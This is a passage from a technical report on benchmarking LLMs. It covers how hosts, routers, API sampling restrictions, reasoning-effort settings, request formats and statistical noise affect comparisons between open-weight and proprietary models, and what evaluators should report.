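DeepSeek's own endpoint led every other host on the tool-calling test by more than three points. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, found all 22 endpoints for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in line with its reference, but the two comparisons used different model versions, tests and baselines. If DeepSeek's service does something that the published weights and instructions don't reproduce, an outside reference deployment would lack it too. When a developer hosts its own model, the evaluator should include that endpoint in the trial.

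### What routing does to reproducibility

Unless the evaluator names a host, a router such as OpenRouter chooses one for each request, so a single benchmark run can use several hosts. Suppose one host would score 90% and another 75%. If the router sends the first host 80% of the questions on Monday, the expected score is 87%. If that host is busy on Tuesday and gets only half, the expected score falls to 82.5%. Asking more questions doesn't solve this, because the router doesn't sample hosts from a stable distribution.

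Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, measured the variation on a political science task. They had eight open-weight models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos through OpenRouter, at temperature 0, and repeated each classification 100 times. The requests went to 33 hosts. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. The same task was perfectly reproducible on the researchers' own hardware.

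Requiring 100 identical labels is a strict standard, since a sentence whose label changes only 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing. The lowest figure therefore means that a colleague who repeats the study will probably get slightly different data, not that three-quarters of the labels were unreliable.

For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within hosts, so naming one host removes only part of it. Changes in batch size, described in the previous section, are one likely cause of the rest, because a busy host processes each request alongside different requests from other users. A host may also run several versions of its software at once.

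*Same Prompt, Different Answer* found a similar contrast in 4,104 experiments with eight models and five API providers. At temperature 0 with a fixed seed, models behind an API reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time, while local copies did so 95.6% of the time. A seed fixes the random draws, but the arithmetic can still vary between runs. In *Content generation parameters*, Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to repeat an answer when the seed is the same.

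### What proprietary APIs let an evaluator set

Proprietary models give evaluators fewer hosts and settings to choose from. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the fields that request token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so nobody outside OpenAI can set the temperature for those models. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning.

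Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k because some values return a 400 error. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, the previous version accepts either a temperature of 1.0 or a top-p of 0.99 on AWS, but not both, and doesn't accept top-k.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, and at that stage users could still adjust top-p. Two later models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore any temperature, top-p or top-k value in a request, according to Schmalbach, a software developer who cites Google's migration guide.

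| Model | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Unsupported | Five effort levels, `low` to `max` |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Omit; some values return an error | Five effort levels; thinking always on |
| Gemini 3 | Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 | `thinking_level` |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | Not covered by the sampling change |

Evaluators are better off when a service rejects an unsupported setting than when it ignores it. If a harness sends temperature 0 to every model, Claude Fable 5.2 may return an error, so the evaluator learns that the setting is unavailable. Gemini 3.6 Flash answers normally at whatever temperature Google has chosen, but the run record still lists 0. Routers can hide the error by dropping the setting. OpenRouter does this with temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, so the request succeeds.

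The remaining control is usually the amount of reasoning, such as the `thinking_level` that Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025), in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, describe for Google's models. This control, too, may not survive a service that sits between the harness and the model:

- Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its own `reasoning.effort` field for Claude 4.6 and newer models. An earlier comparison that requested high effort for every model through that field didn't pass the request on to Claude.
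- Vercel, which runs a similar gateway, translates every effort level except low into high for Gemini 3 models. Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini 3* translates medium into medium. The same request can therefore produce different amounts of reasoning from the same model.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a more intensive pro mode, which only OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure apply, according to OpenRouter. The router removes the field before it sends a request to hosts that don't support it.

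Anthropic's API also restricts how a harness can request answers. With Claude Fable 5.2, it returns an error if the request forces a particular tool call, which some harnesses do to get answers in a fixed format. It also returns an error if the harness edits earlier messages and then sends back the reasoning that followed them. An agent harness that trims old tool results to save space can trigger this second error partway through a task. Evaluators should count these errors separately from wrong answers, because the API rejected the request before the model could answer.

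Safety filters are another hidden component. When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.2, an optional setting sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 instead. This is convenient in a product, but in a benchmark it would credit Fable with another model's answers, so evaluators should leave the setting off and report the refusals.

### Which version is answering

OpenAI has sold many models under dated names, such as `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13`, that let an evaluator request the same version each time. OpenAI does retire these versions, and has announced that this one will shut down on 1 April 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the undated `gpt-6-astra` as the default version of its newer flagship. A later edition of Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists names such as `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`, which also have a version number but no date. Anthropic says it doesn't update the weights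 or configuration behind an existing model name.

A fixed model name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, because the developer can still change or break the software that runs the model. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had made some Claude responses worse during August and early September, while the model names stayed the same. One sent some requests to servers configured for a longer context window, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, could make the sampling step miss the most probable token.

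A benchmark run in those weeks could have understated Claude's ability, just as a faulty host understates an open-weight model's. But anyone with enough hardware can run GLM-5.3 on its official weights and find out whether a host is losing accuracy. Nobody outside the developer can do that for Claude or GPT-6, so the number of faults that developers disclose is a poor guide to how many occur. The open weights also remain available after a host withdraws the model, whereas tests of a proprietary version can't be repeated once it shuts down.

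### The request format can change the score

Most hosts accept OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so evaluators tend to use it for everything, but some models work better with another format. Epoch AI cites a report from MiniMax, a developer of open-weight models, that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on TAU-Bench through the company's own API format than through standard Chat Completions. OpenAI reports that its newer Responses format improves results by up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

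Such gaps probably arise because a reasoning model plans in its reasoning, calls a tool, and needs that plan again when the result arrives. If the format has no place for earlier reasoning, or the harness leaves it out, the model has to reconstruct the plan at every step. Anthropic tells developers to return thinking blocks unchanged on every turn, and the Artificial Analysis reference for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also sends earlier reasoning back. Omitting earlier reasoning should hardly affect a benchmark with one question and one answer.

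MiniMax reported the 23-point figure itself, and Epoch AI doesn't describe the test in detail, so the figure is better evidence that the problem can be large than of how large it usually is. The mistake is easy to make with open-weight models, because nothing stops a harness from discarding the reasoning. GPT-6 Astra supports tool calls only through the Responses format, so the evaluator has to switch to that format.

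### Selecting an endpoint

The evaluator can first rule out hosts whose output cap or context window is smaller than the benchmark needs, using the calculations from the earlier sections. For GLM-5.3, this step alone would remove the endpoints that scored 7.6% and 24.8% on HLE-250.

The model developer's own endpoint is usually the safest choice, unless the test questions have to stay private. The alternative is to copy a reference deployment. Artificial Analysis publishes the engine version, hardware and main launch options for each of its references, so an evaluator can reproduce the setup on similar rented hardware. Renting the hardware for a few hours can be enough to produce a baseline for judging cheaper hosts.

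If requests go through a router, the evaluator should name one host and turn off *fallbacks*, which send a request to another host when the named one is unavailable. On OpenRouter, this means setting `allow_fallbacks` to false. The run will then stop or return errors if the host goes down, but every answer will come from the same host. The evaluator should still check each response for the name of the host that produced it.

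The evaluator next sends a *canary set*, a small fixed group of requests, to the reference and to each candidate host. It might contain 20 hard questions that need long reasoning, 10 tool calls with different types of argument, and one prompt of the benchmark's maximum length with a code near the start. The evaluator also sends a few of the questions at the lowest and highest effort settings.

Such a set is too small to compare accuracy, but most of the faults in this section show up in other ways. If an output cap cuts off half of the long answers, five such answers have a 97% chance of including at least one that was cut off. If a host's model produces 30% less reasoning than the reference, accuracy may fall by only seven points, which could take hundreds of answers to confirm, but the drop in average token count is often visible in a few dozen. If a fault affects 10% of requests, as a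 single broken server might, 20 requests have an 88% chance of including at least one affected request.

The canary questions shouldn't come from the benchmark itself. Suppose 20 hosts serve a model equally well and the evaluator runs GPQA-Diamond once on each. With the 3.1-point standard deviation calculated in the first section, reporting the best of the 20 scores would overstate the open-weight model's accuracy by nearly 6 points on average.

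During the full run, the harness has to separate failures of the service from wrong answers:

| What comes back | Likely source | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-limit or overload error | Host | Send fewer requests at once and retry |
| Timeout, or a stream that ends early | Host or harness | Raise the harness's timeout and retry; change host if long answers keep failing |
| Answer cut off below the requested output limit | Host's cap | Change host and rerun the whole benchmark |
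| Success code, but no text and no tool call | Host's parser or the model | Read the raw reply before deciding |
| Complete but wrong answer | Model | Count it as wrong |

In the fourth case, Moustafa describes replies with a success code and 345 generated tokens in which all the text was in the reasoning field and the answer was empty. Retrying is sensible in a product, but in a benchmark it gives the model a second attempt if the model itself ended without answering. If the raw reasoning contains a finished reply, the host's parser is probably at fault, and another host should return the same kind of answer properly. If several hosts return nothing for the same question, the evaluator should count it as wrong.

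Discarding timeouts would also bias the score, but upwards, because the questions that take longest tend to be the hard ones. The evaluator should get an answer to every question before calculating the score, even if that means rerunning all of them on a faster host.

Hosts and developers change their services without notice. Pape and colleagues recommend repeating important evaluations on managed services and treating the results as specific to their date. Rerunning the canary set at the end of the benchmark is an easy way to check whether the endpoint changed during the run. The same set works for a proprietary API, where a sudden change in reasoning length or tool-call format may be the only sign of a fault that an outsider can see.

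## Choosing settings for several models and judging whether a gap is real

Once every model runs on a sound server or endpoint, the evaluator has to decide whether to give them all the same settings. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the proprietary Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 on its Intelligence Index at low reasoning effort and 58 at maximum effort. The index is a weighted average of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The best open-weight models at the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32 at maximum effort. Claude therefore led them by 3 points when it ran at low effort and by 26 when it ran at maximum effort.

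### Four policies and the question each one answers

| Policy | Question it answers | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Identical settings for all models | How do the models compare under one fixed set of conditions? | The shared values may suit some models and cripple others |
| Each developer's recommended settings | What can the weights do when run as intended? | Developers may have chosen the values to do well on popular benchmarks |
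| Settings tuned for each model, with equal effort | What is the best attainable result? | Tuning can fit the test |
| Defaults as shipped | What does an ordinary user get? | An open-weight model has no single default |

*Identical settings* are the easiest to describe and copy, and they give the evaluator no way to favour a model. ToolFailBench and SyntaxBench, described earlier, both used temperature 0 throughout their main runs. The policy makes most sense when the conditions are fixed in actual use. If a company's software cuts every reply at 2,000 tokens, the company can use a comparison at 2,000 tokens to decide which model to buy, even if another model would score higher with a higher limit.

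The advantage of following the *developer's recommendations* is that someone who knows the model chose the values before the evaluator saw any scores. Artificial Analysis does much of this for its index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists "identical conditions" as a principle, but the same rules can give different models different settings. Reasoning models run at a temperature of 0.6 and others at 0, unless the developer recommends another value. Reasoning models may write as many tokens as their developers allow, while others normally get 16,384.

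*Tuning* is common at product launches, but companies rarely put equal effort into tuning every model. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined the tables that four companies published with new models in one week. A company may search at length for a good configuration and run its own model with the newest harness and the highest reasoning setting, but take its rivals' scores from older or outside results. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in both Anthropic's and Google's tables, but 68.3% in Meta's. Google copied its figure from Anthropic, so the two matching scores count as one measurement.

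*Defaults as shipped* describe what people get when they change nothing. For its benchmarking hub, Epoch AI uses each API's default temperature and an empty system prompt. This works well for a proprietary model with one API. But for Qwen3, vLLM, llama.cpp and older versions of Ollama could each apply a different default temperature, and Ollama's default context window depends on the graphics card. An evaluator can reasonably test "Ollama's defaults on a 16 GB card", but should label the result that way because it describes that particular installation.

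### Why identical numbers can be unequal treatment

A shared output limit can lower one model's score much more than another's. In one case, a 16K limit widened Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Qwen3-Next from 2 points to 13. A shared temperature of 0 can also cause one model to get stuck in loops without harming another.

Effort levels with the same name affect models differently. According to Artificial Analysis, going from maximum to low effort lowers Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the index by 29 points and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 20. An evaluator who set both to "low" for fairness would therefore lower Sonnet's score by 9 points more than Sol's.

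Even a rule about answer format can affect models unequally. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA-Diamond for a reply without a line such as "Answer: B", and three older open-weight models scored below the 25% that guessing would give. Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 averaged 15%, and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%. These scores are a fair measure of whether the models can be used in software that needs this format, but they understate the models' scientific knowledge.

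To compare weights, it is better to apply one rule to all models and let the settings differ. The evaluator might give each model the output limit at which fewer than 1% of its answers are cut off, which could be 4,000 tokens for one and 64,000 for another. Each model runs with its developer's sampling values, or with a fallback chosen in advance if the developer gives none. The questions, prompt wording, tools, scorer and number of attempts stay the same for every model. If resources allow, a second run under another policy, such as defaults as shipped, would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of policy.

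### How tuning fits the test

Reporting the best of ten configurations on GPQA-Diamond inflates a score, just as reporting the best of 20 hosts does. Even if the configurations make no real difference, picking the best result can add about 5 points, which is an unfair advantage over a model that was run only once. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", which means raising the score by trial and error without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

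The remedy is to tune on questions outside the benchmark. An evaluator could test six configurations of each model on 200 practice questions, fix the best one for each model, and only then run the benchmark. The choice may still depend on luck, but that luck can't inflate the final score because the benchmark questions weren't used to choose the configuration.

Trying the same number of configurations for each model may still slightly favour an open-weight model, which has many more settings to adjust. GPT-6 Astra accepts no temperature or top-p, so its six configurations can differ only in effort level, prompt and a few other options.

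### Unequal settings in three published benchmarks

Many published comparisons mix these policies, often for practical reasons. Mixing them matters only if it could have changed the results, and the papers sometimes contain enough evidence to judge that.

Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *FEM-Bench*, tested six proprietary and four open-weight models on 33 programming tasks from engineering mechanics. They set the temperature to 0.1 because, they say, this is common practice for code generation and within the range providers recommend for it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini don't accept a temperature setting, so they ran at the temperature OpenAI sets. The researchers set reasoning to high on the three models that offered the setting, all proprietary, and chose a maximum output length for each model.

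Separate output limits for each model are sensible if each is high enough. If a limit is too low, the model's code can be cut off and fail the whole task, because FEM-Bench marks code that it can't parse as incorrect. Truncation rates for each model would show whether this happened. FEM-Bench also reports an automatic search for better prompts, which found no general improvement. This is good evidence that the prompt wasn't limiting the models' performance, but it doesn't test the output limits.

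The high reasoning setting could have favoured the proprietary models, but it can't explain their whole lead. Claude Opus 4.5 ran without it and solved 28 of the 33 tasks, one fewer than Gemini 3 Pro. The temperature used may even have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score, since Google recommends 1.0 for Gemini 3. Over five attempts, Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 tasks at least once but only 26 every time. Its results on four tasks therefore varied between attempts, so the one-task gap between the top two means little.

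*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no answer, such as a word problem with a missing number. It limited answers to 4,000 tokens and used a temperature of 0.8 "unless otherwise specified". At least one exception was probably unavoidable, because the models included OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI's reasoning models of that period didn't accept a temperature setting. A temperature of 0.8 is also above the 0.5 to 0.7 that DeepSeek recommends for the open-weight DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, and 4,000 tokens can be too few for that model's long reasoning.

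These settings could have affected the paper's best-known result, that two open-weight reasoning models abstained 24% less than the models they were built from. But the researchers also varied the reasoning budget, and a larger one generally made abstention worse while improving accuracy on answerable questions. If cut-off reasoning had caused the drop, a larger budget should have reduced it. The settings also produced no obvious gap between open and proprietary models, since the open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best averages.

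The third case is Kim and colleagues' test of 14 models, discussed earlier for its sampling settings. Their benchmark, OAKS, repeats each question at every stage of a story. One part uses short synthetic facts and the other uses 39 novels. All the models could generate up to 4,096 tokens, and Gemini had a separate limit of 8,192 thinking tokens. When Gemini 3 Pro used up its limit without giving an answer, the researchers raised it to 32,768.

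Their reason was sound, since an unfinished answer is weak evidence of a model's ability. But a single rule would have given the same extension to any other model that reached the output limit. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B and the two gpt-oss models were the most likely to need it, because they reason before they answer. gpt-oss-20b scored 22.4% on the synthetic part, below the much smaller Qwen3 4B at 26.4%. The output limit and the sampling values borrowed from Qwen are both possible causes.

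The raised limit doesn't account for the proprietary lead, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat every open-weight model without it. The choice of thinking mode mattered much more. Most of the open-weight models were non-thinking versions, while the main results for Gemini had thinking on. These are the scores on the synthetic part:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B (open-weight) | 35.8% | 43.6% |
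| Qwen3 235B (open-weight) | 46.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 66.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led Qwen3 235B by 13.5 points in the main results but trailed it by 3.9 with thinking off in both models. On the novels, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above Qwen3 235B's 64.7% both without thinking (67.3%) and with it (65.6%).

The context windows also differed. Gemini had a million tokens and the gpt-oss and Gemma models had 131,000, while the researchers' hardware limited Qwen3 235B to about 133,000. The novels average about 151,000 tokens, so some models lost the opening chapters of longer novels. This probably had little effect on the scores. When Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3 30B only the latest 30 chunks of text, about 60,000 tokens, it scored 62.6% on the novels, versus 62.8% with its full window.

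### The standard error of a score

Even with fair settings, a gap between two scores can be due to chance. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on a very large set of similar questions. For a single run, the first section's formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), also gives the standard error, which is 3.1 points for a score of 75% on GPQA-Diamond. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, in each direction, from 69% to 81%.

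Two kinds of luck contribute to the standard error. One is which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and the other is which tokens the engine happens to draw. Repeated runs reduce only the second. With *K* runs, the standard error is

√((*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*)

where *V* is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and *W* is the average variance within a question from one run to the next.

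Suppose a model always solves 65% of the questions, never solves 15%, and has an even chance on the other 20%. Its expected score is 75%, with *V* = 0.1375 and *W* = 0.05:

| Runs | Scatter from sampling alone | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 0.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 16 | 0.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.6 points |

Sixteen runs on GPQA-Diamond nearly eliminate the sampling noise, but most of the uncertainty remains because the benchmark has only 198 questions. Epoch AI ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on it 16 times and still reports a standard error of 3 points.

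A large number of answers can make a result seem more precise than it is. Kim and colleagues ran each model once and argue that the number of answers, about 67,000 per model on the novels, makes the comparison reliable. But these answers came from 870 questions, each repeated about 78 times as the book progressed, and a model that misunderstands a character in one chapter will often still do so in the next. It is safer to treat the sample as 870 questions, though even that may overstate the precision because questions about the same book may be related. With 870 questions, a score near 76% has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Pro on the novels, 76.7% to 75.5%, could easily be chance. The 12-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B is far too large to be explained by chance.

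### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose model A answers 154 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly (77.8%) and model B answers 142 (71.7%). If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

which is 4.4 points here. The 6.1-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

But both models answered the same questions, and a *paired comparison* uses this fact. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide which is better. Let *b* be the number that only A gets right and *c* the number that only B gets right. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

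*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. The result depends on how often the models disagree:

| | Only A right | Only B right | *z* | Chance of so uneven a split between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models mostly agree | 20 | 8 | 2.27 | About 4% |
| Models often disagree | 45 | 33 | 1.36 | About 21% |

The scores are 77.8% and 71.7% in both rows, but only the first row is reasonable evidence that A is better. The last column uses exact coin-toss probabilities, which are slightly more conservative than *z* for small counts.

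When each model is run several times, the evaluator averages each model's results on each question and subtracts one model's average from the other's. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. A gap of more than about two standard errors is statistically significant.

A paired test requires each model's result on every question, which a leaderboard with one percentage per model doesn't provide. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluation can't become a rigorous science without such data, which researchers can also use to diagnose individual failures.

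Detecting a small gap takes many questions. If two models disagree on 14% of the questions, as in the first row, a benchmark needs about 1,360 questions for even a 50% chance that a true 2-point gap will be statistically significant. GSM8K has about that many, and GPQA-Diamond has a seventh as many.

Ranking many models also makes it likely that some gaps will look real by chance. A table of 20 models contains 190 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, we would expect nine or ten pairs to differ significantly at the 5% level. That threshold is fine for comparing two models chosen in advance, but an evaluator who searches the table for gaps needs a stricter threshold or a fresh run to confirm them.

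### Testing the effect of prompts and temperatures

These calculations also apply to tests of settings. In Epoch AI's experiment with gpt-oss, for example, average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures. At face value, a better prompt or temperature can raise a score by 6 points, which is more than the lead many models have over their nearest rivals.

If each average has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so the 6-point gap is 1.4 standard errors. It is also the gap between the best and worst results. Even if the four settings had no real effect, a 3-point standard error would produce a best-to-worst gap of about 6 points on average. Epoch AI also reports that the differences weren't statistically significant.

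There could still be a small real effect. Every configuration answered the same 198 questions, so a paired analysis would be more likely to detect it, and a longer benchmark would improve the chances further. Epoch AI limits its conclusion to modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks. On agent benchmarks, scores can differ even when all the inference settings match. Changing the scaffold, the software that runs the agent, moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15%, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point spread from the computer's resources alone.

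### The measured lag between open and proprietary models

The gap that attracts most attention is the one between the best open-weight and proprietary models, usually given as a length of time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched or exceeded it. The lag is the time since then:

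| Open-weight model | Score | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 175 days | 177 days |

The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model overall, and Amazon Ergo was the best open-weight model from the United States. Kimi's lag grew by 29 days only because that much time passed. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites an estimate of the same order from a Mozilla report.

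The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers, so that models from different years can share a scale. A common scale matters because benchmarks go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

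A fairly small error in a score can change the lag by months. Ergo scores 14 points below Kimi, and its lag is 84 days longer. If unsuitable settings had lowered Ergo's score by those 14 points, nearly half of its measured lag would be an error. Because the proprietary frontier rises in steps, losing one point can add months to the lag or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the score crosses a step.

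### Evidence that settings explain much of the lag

The effects described in earlier sections are large enough to distort comparisons. An output cap of 32,000 tokens lowered GLM-5.3's score by nearly 39 points on a set of hard questions, and 24 of 103 hosted endpoints fell measurably short of their references. On OAKS, turning thinking off in both models reversed Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Qwen3 235B. An index that ran open-weight models with faults like these would overstate how far they lag behind proprietary models.

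Reasoning effort also has a very large effect on the size of the gap. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* shows each model on the Progress Index at its highest-scoring effort. This is a reasonable way to measure the frontier, but it doesn't reflect what a user gets from Claude Opus 5.5 at its default of medium effort. Opus 5.5 also cost about ten times as much per task at maximum effort as at low effort, so the gap could be quite different if models were compared at equal cost.

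### Evidence that settings explain little of it

The settings behind the index avoid most of the known faults. Reasoning models get their developers' maximum output length and recommended temperature. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and doesn't publish results affected by persistent API failures, so failures at a busy host shouldn't count as wrong answers. But a host can still apply a lower output limit than it advertises, or mishandle tool calls, without any request failing.

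Kimi K3.1 Pro provides stronger evidence. In October 2026 it scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Its weights weren't released until 4 November, so the October score must have come from a copy run by its developer or a partner with early access. A laptop's default settings or a careless third-party host therefore can't explain the gap.

The gap is also wide on individual tests. On HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi 37%. The difference is about 15 standard errors, too large to be noise. Bad settings could explain the whole gap only if they had spoiled at least 31% of Kimi's answers, and a fault of that size would be obvious in the truncation rate or the raw replies.

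A comparison of developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores with independent runs points the same way. Epoch AI chose the best model it had tested from each of eight developers:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
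| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3 (open-weight) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (open-weight) | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is significant. If independent evaluators tended to handicap open-weight models, those models should fall further below their developers' scores than proprietary models do. On average, open-weight models fall short by 0.1 points and proprietary models by 1.3. The Mistral figure in the second column comes from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed, but without it the average open-weight shortfall is 1.0 points, still no larger than the proprietary one.

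The comparison is limited to one benchmark with short final answers, and Epoch AI's standard errors are 2 to 3 points. Both runs used the same 198 questions, but the test treats the developer's run as if it had used different ones, so it could easily miss a real difference of 3 points. The agreement also isn't entirely independent, because Epoch AI has to experiment until it can reproduce known scores when it evaluates open-weight models through third-party hosts. The close match shows that an evaluator can run these models properly with care, but may do much worse without it.

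Settings can also lower a proprietary model's score by many points in a careful evaluation. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, but Epoch AI measured 55%, a gap of more than three standard errors. Epoch AI believes that differences in evaluation settings caused the gap but couldn't identify them, because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

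In a well-run index, the choice of tests seems to matter more than the settings. When Artificial Analysis replaced or upgraded several tests in October 2026, the leader's margin over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different mixtures of tests, but the change shows how much the measured gap depends on which tests the index includes.

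The evidence suggests that wrong settings account for only a small part of the lag in an index run this carefully, perhaps a few weeks for some models. Nobody has measured that share directly. That would require running the same tests on reference deployments of the leading open-weight models and recalculating the lag from those scores. But in a comparison between a proprietary API and an open-weight model on a laptop's default settings, the settings could account for the entire gap.

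## Reporting the settings, and reading a comparison that omits them

A score produced with sound settings is still hard to interpret if the evaluator doesn't publish them. Readers can't tell whether an open-weight model lost because of its weights or the context window it was run with, and nobody can repeat the run. Two large surveys suggest that most published scores have this problem.

### How much goes unreported

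Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers accepted by five leading machine learning and language conferences from 2023 to 2025. Researchers ran open-weight models locally in 9,018 of them. Of those 9,018 papers, 2,257 had no code or project link, and only 820 of the 2,257 (36%) named the inference engine.

Papers that share code do somewhat better. Of the 6,098 GitHub repositories, 3,860 (63%) contained a file specifying the software environment. The share rises to 68% after excluding the 460 repositories that were deleted or held no source code. This test is lenient because a file counts even if it lists vLLM without a version number. Environment files also often omit launch options such as the context window.

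A language model, Qwen3-235B, classified the papers. The researchers checked 50 papers at each of three stages and agreed with it on 88% of decisions about relevance, 96% about code links and 94% about engine names. Its errors at the first stage were mostly missed papers that used little-known models, so 9,018 is probably too low. At the last stage it sometimes mistook a low-level library for an engine, so the true share naming one may be slightly below 36%. Its instructions also allowed papers that used open-weight models through a hosted API, so not all 9,018 ran the models locally.

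Leaderboards and developers' announcements omit even more. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public results into one database and checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For most benchmarks it required only two settings, the temperature and the output limit, yet 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one required setting. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' entries contained none of the required settings, and the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

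Part of the database comes from leaderboards, so it may be missing some of these settings even when they appear in a paper or appendix. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature, and for those the evaluator should record it as unsupported.

### What to report for each kind of access

What an evaluator can report depends on who runs the model. The first three rows below follow recommendations by Pape and colleagues. The last row adapts their advice on managed services to proprietary models and adds settings from earlier sections.

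| Access | What to report |
|---|---|
| Self-hosted | Engine and version, exact weights and precision, hardware, sampling parameters, chat template, optimisation settings |
| Managed host | Provider, exact model name, date, all API parameters, any revision or fingerprint in the response |
| Router | Router and API version, routing rules, provider and model behind each request, retries and fallbacks |
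| Proprietary API | Everything listed for a managed host, plus effort level, reasoning tokens used, request format, and settings that the service rejects or ignores |

A *fingerprint* is a code that lets users notice when the provider has changed its system. Few of these fields help if the model name can later refer to different weights. Verma therefore recommends recording exact revisions and a *hash* of the chat template. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does.

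Verma also asks for the output limit, the distribution of answer lengths, the share of answers that reached the limit, and the stopping conditions. The evaluator should create the run record before launching the model, because a record reconstructed later may omit the setting that changed the score. An automatic check can then reject records with missing fields or with a revision listed as "main", which the developer can update at any time.

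For benchmarks with tools, Tang and Zheng add the tool-call parser to the list. They recommend using the same serving interface for every model when comparing models under a standard protocol. A comparison of complete systems can give each model its own parser, but the report should describe the whole configuration.

### What the standards ask for

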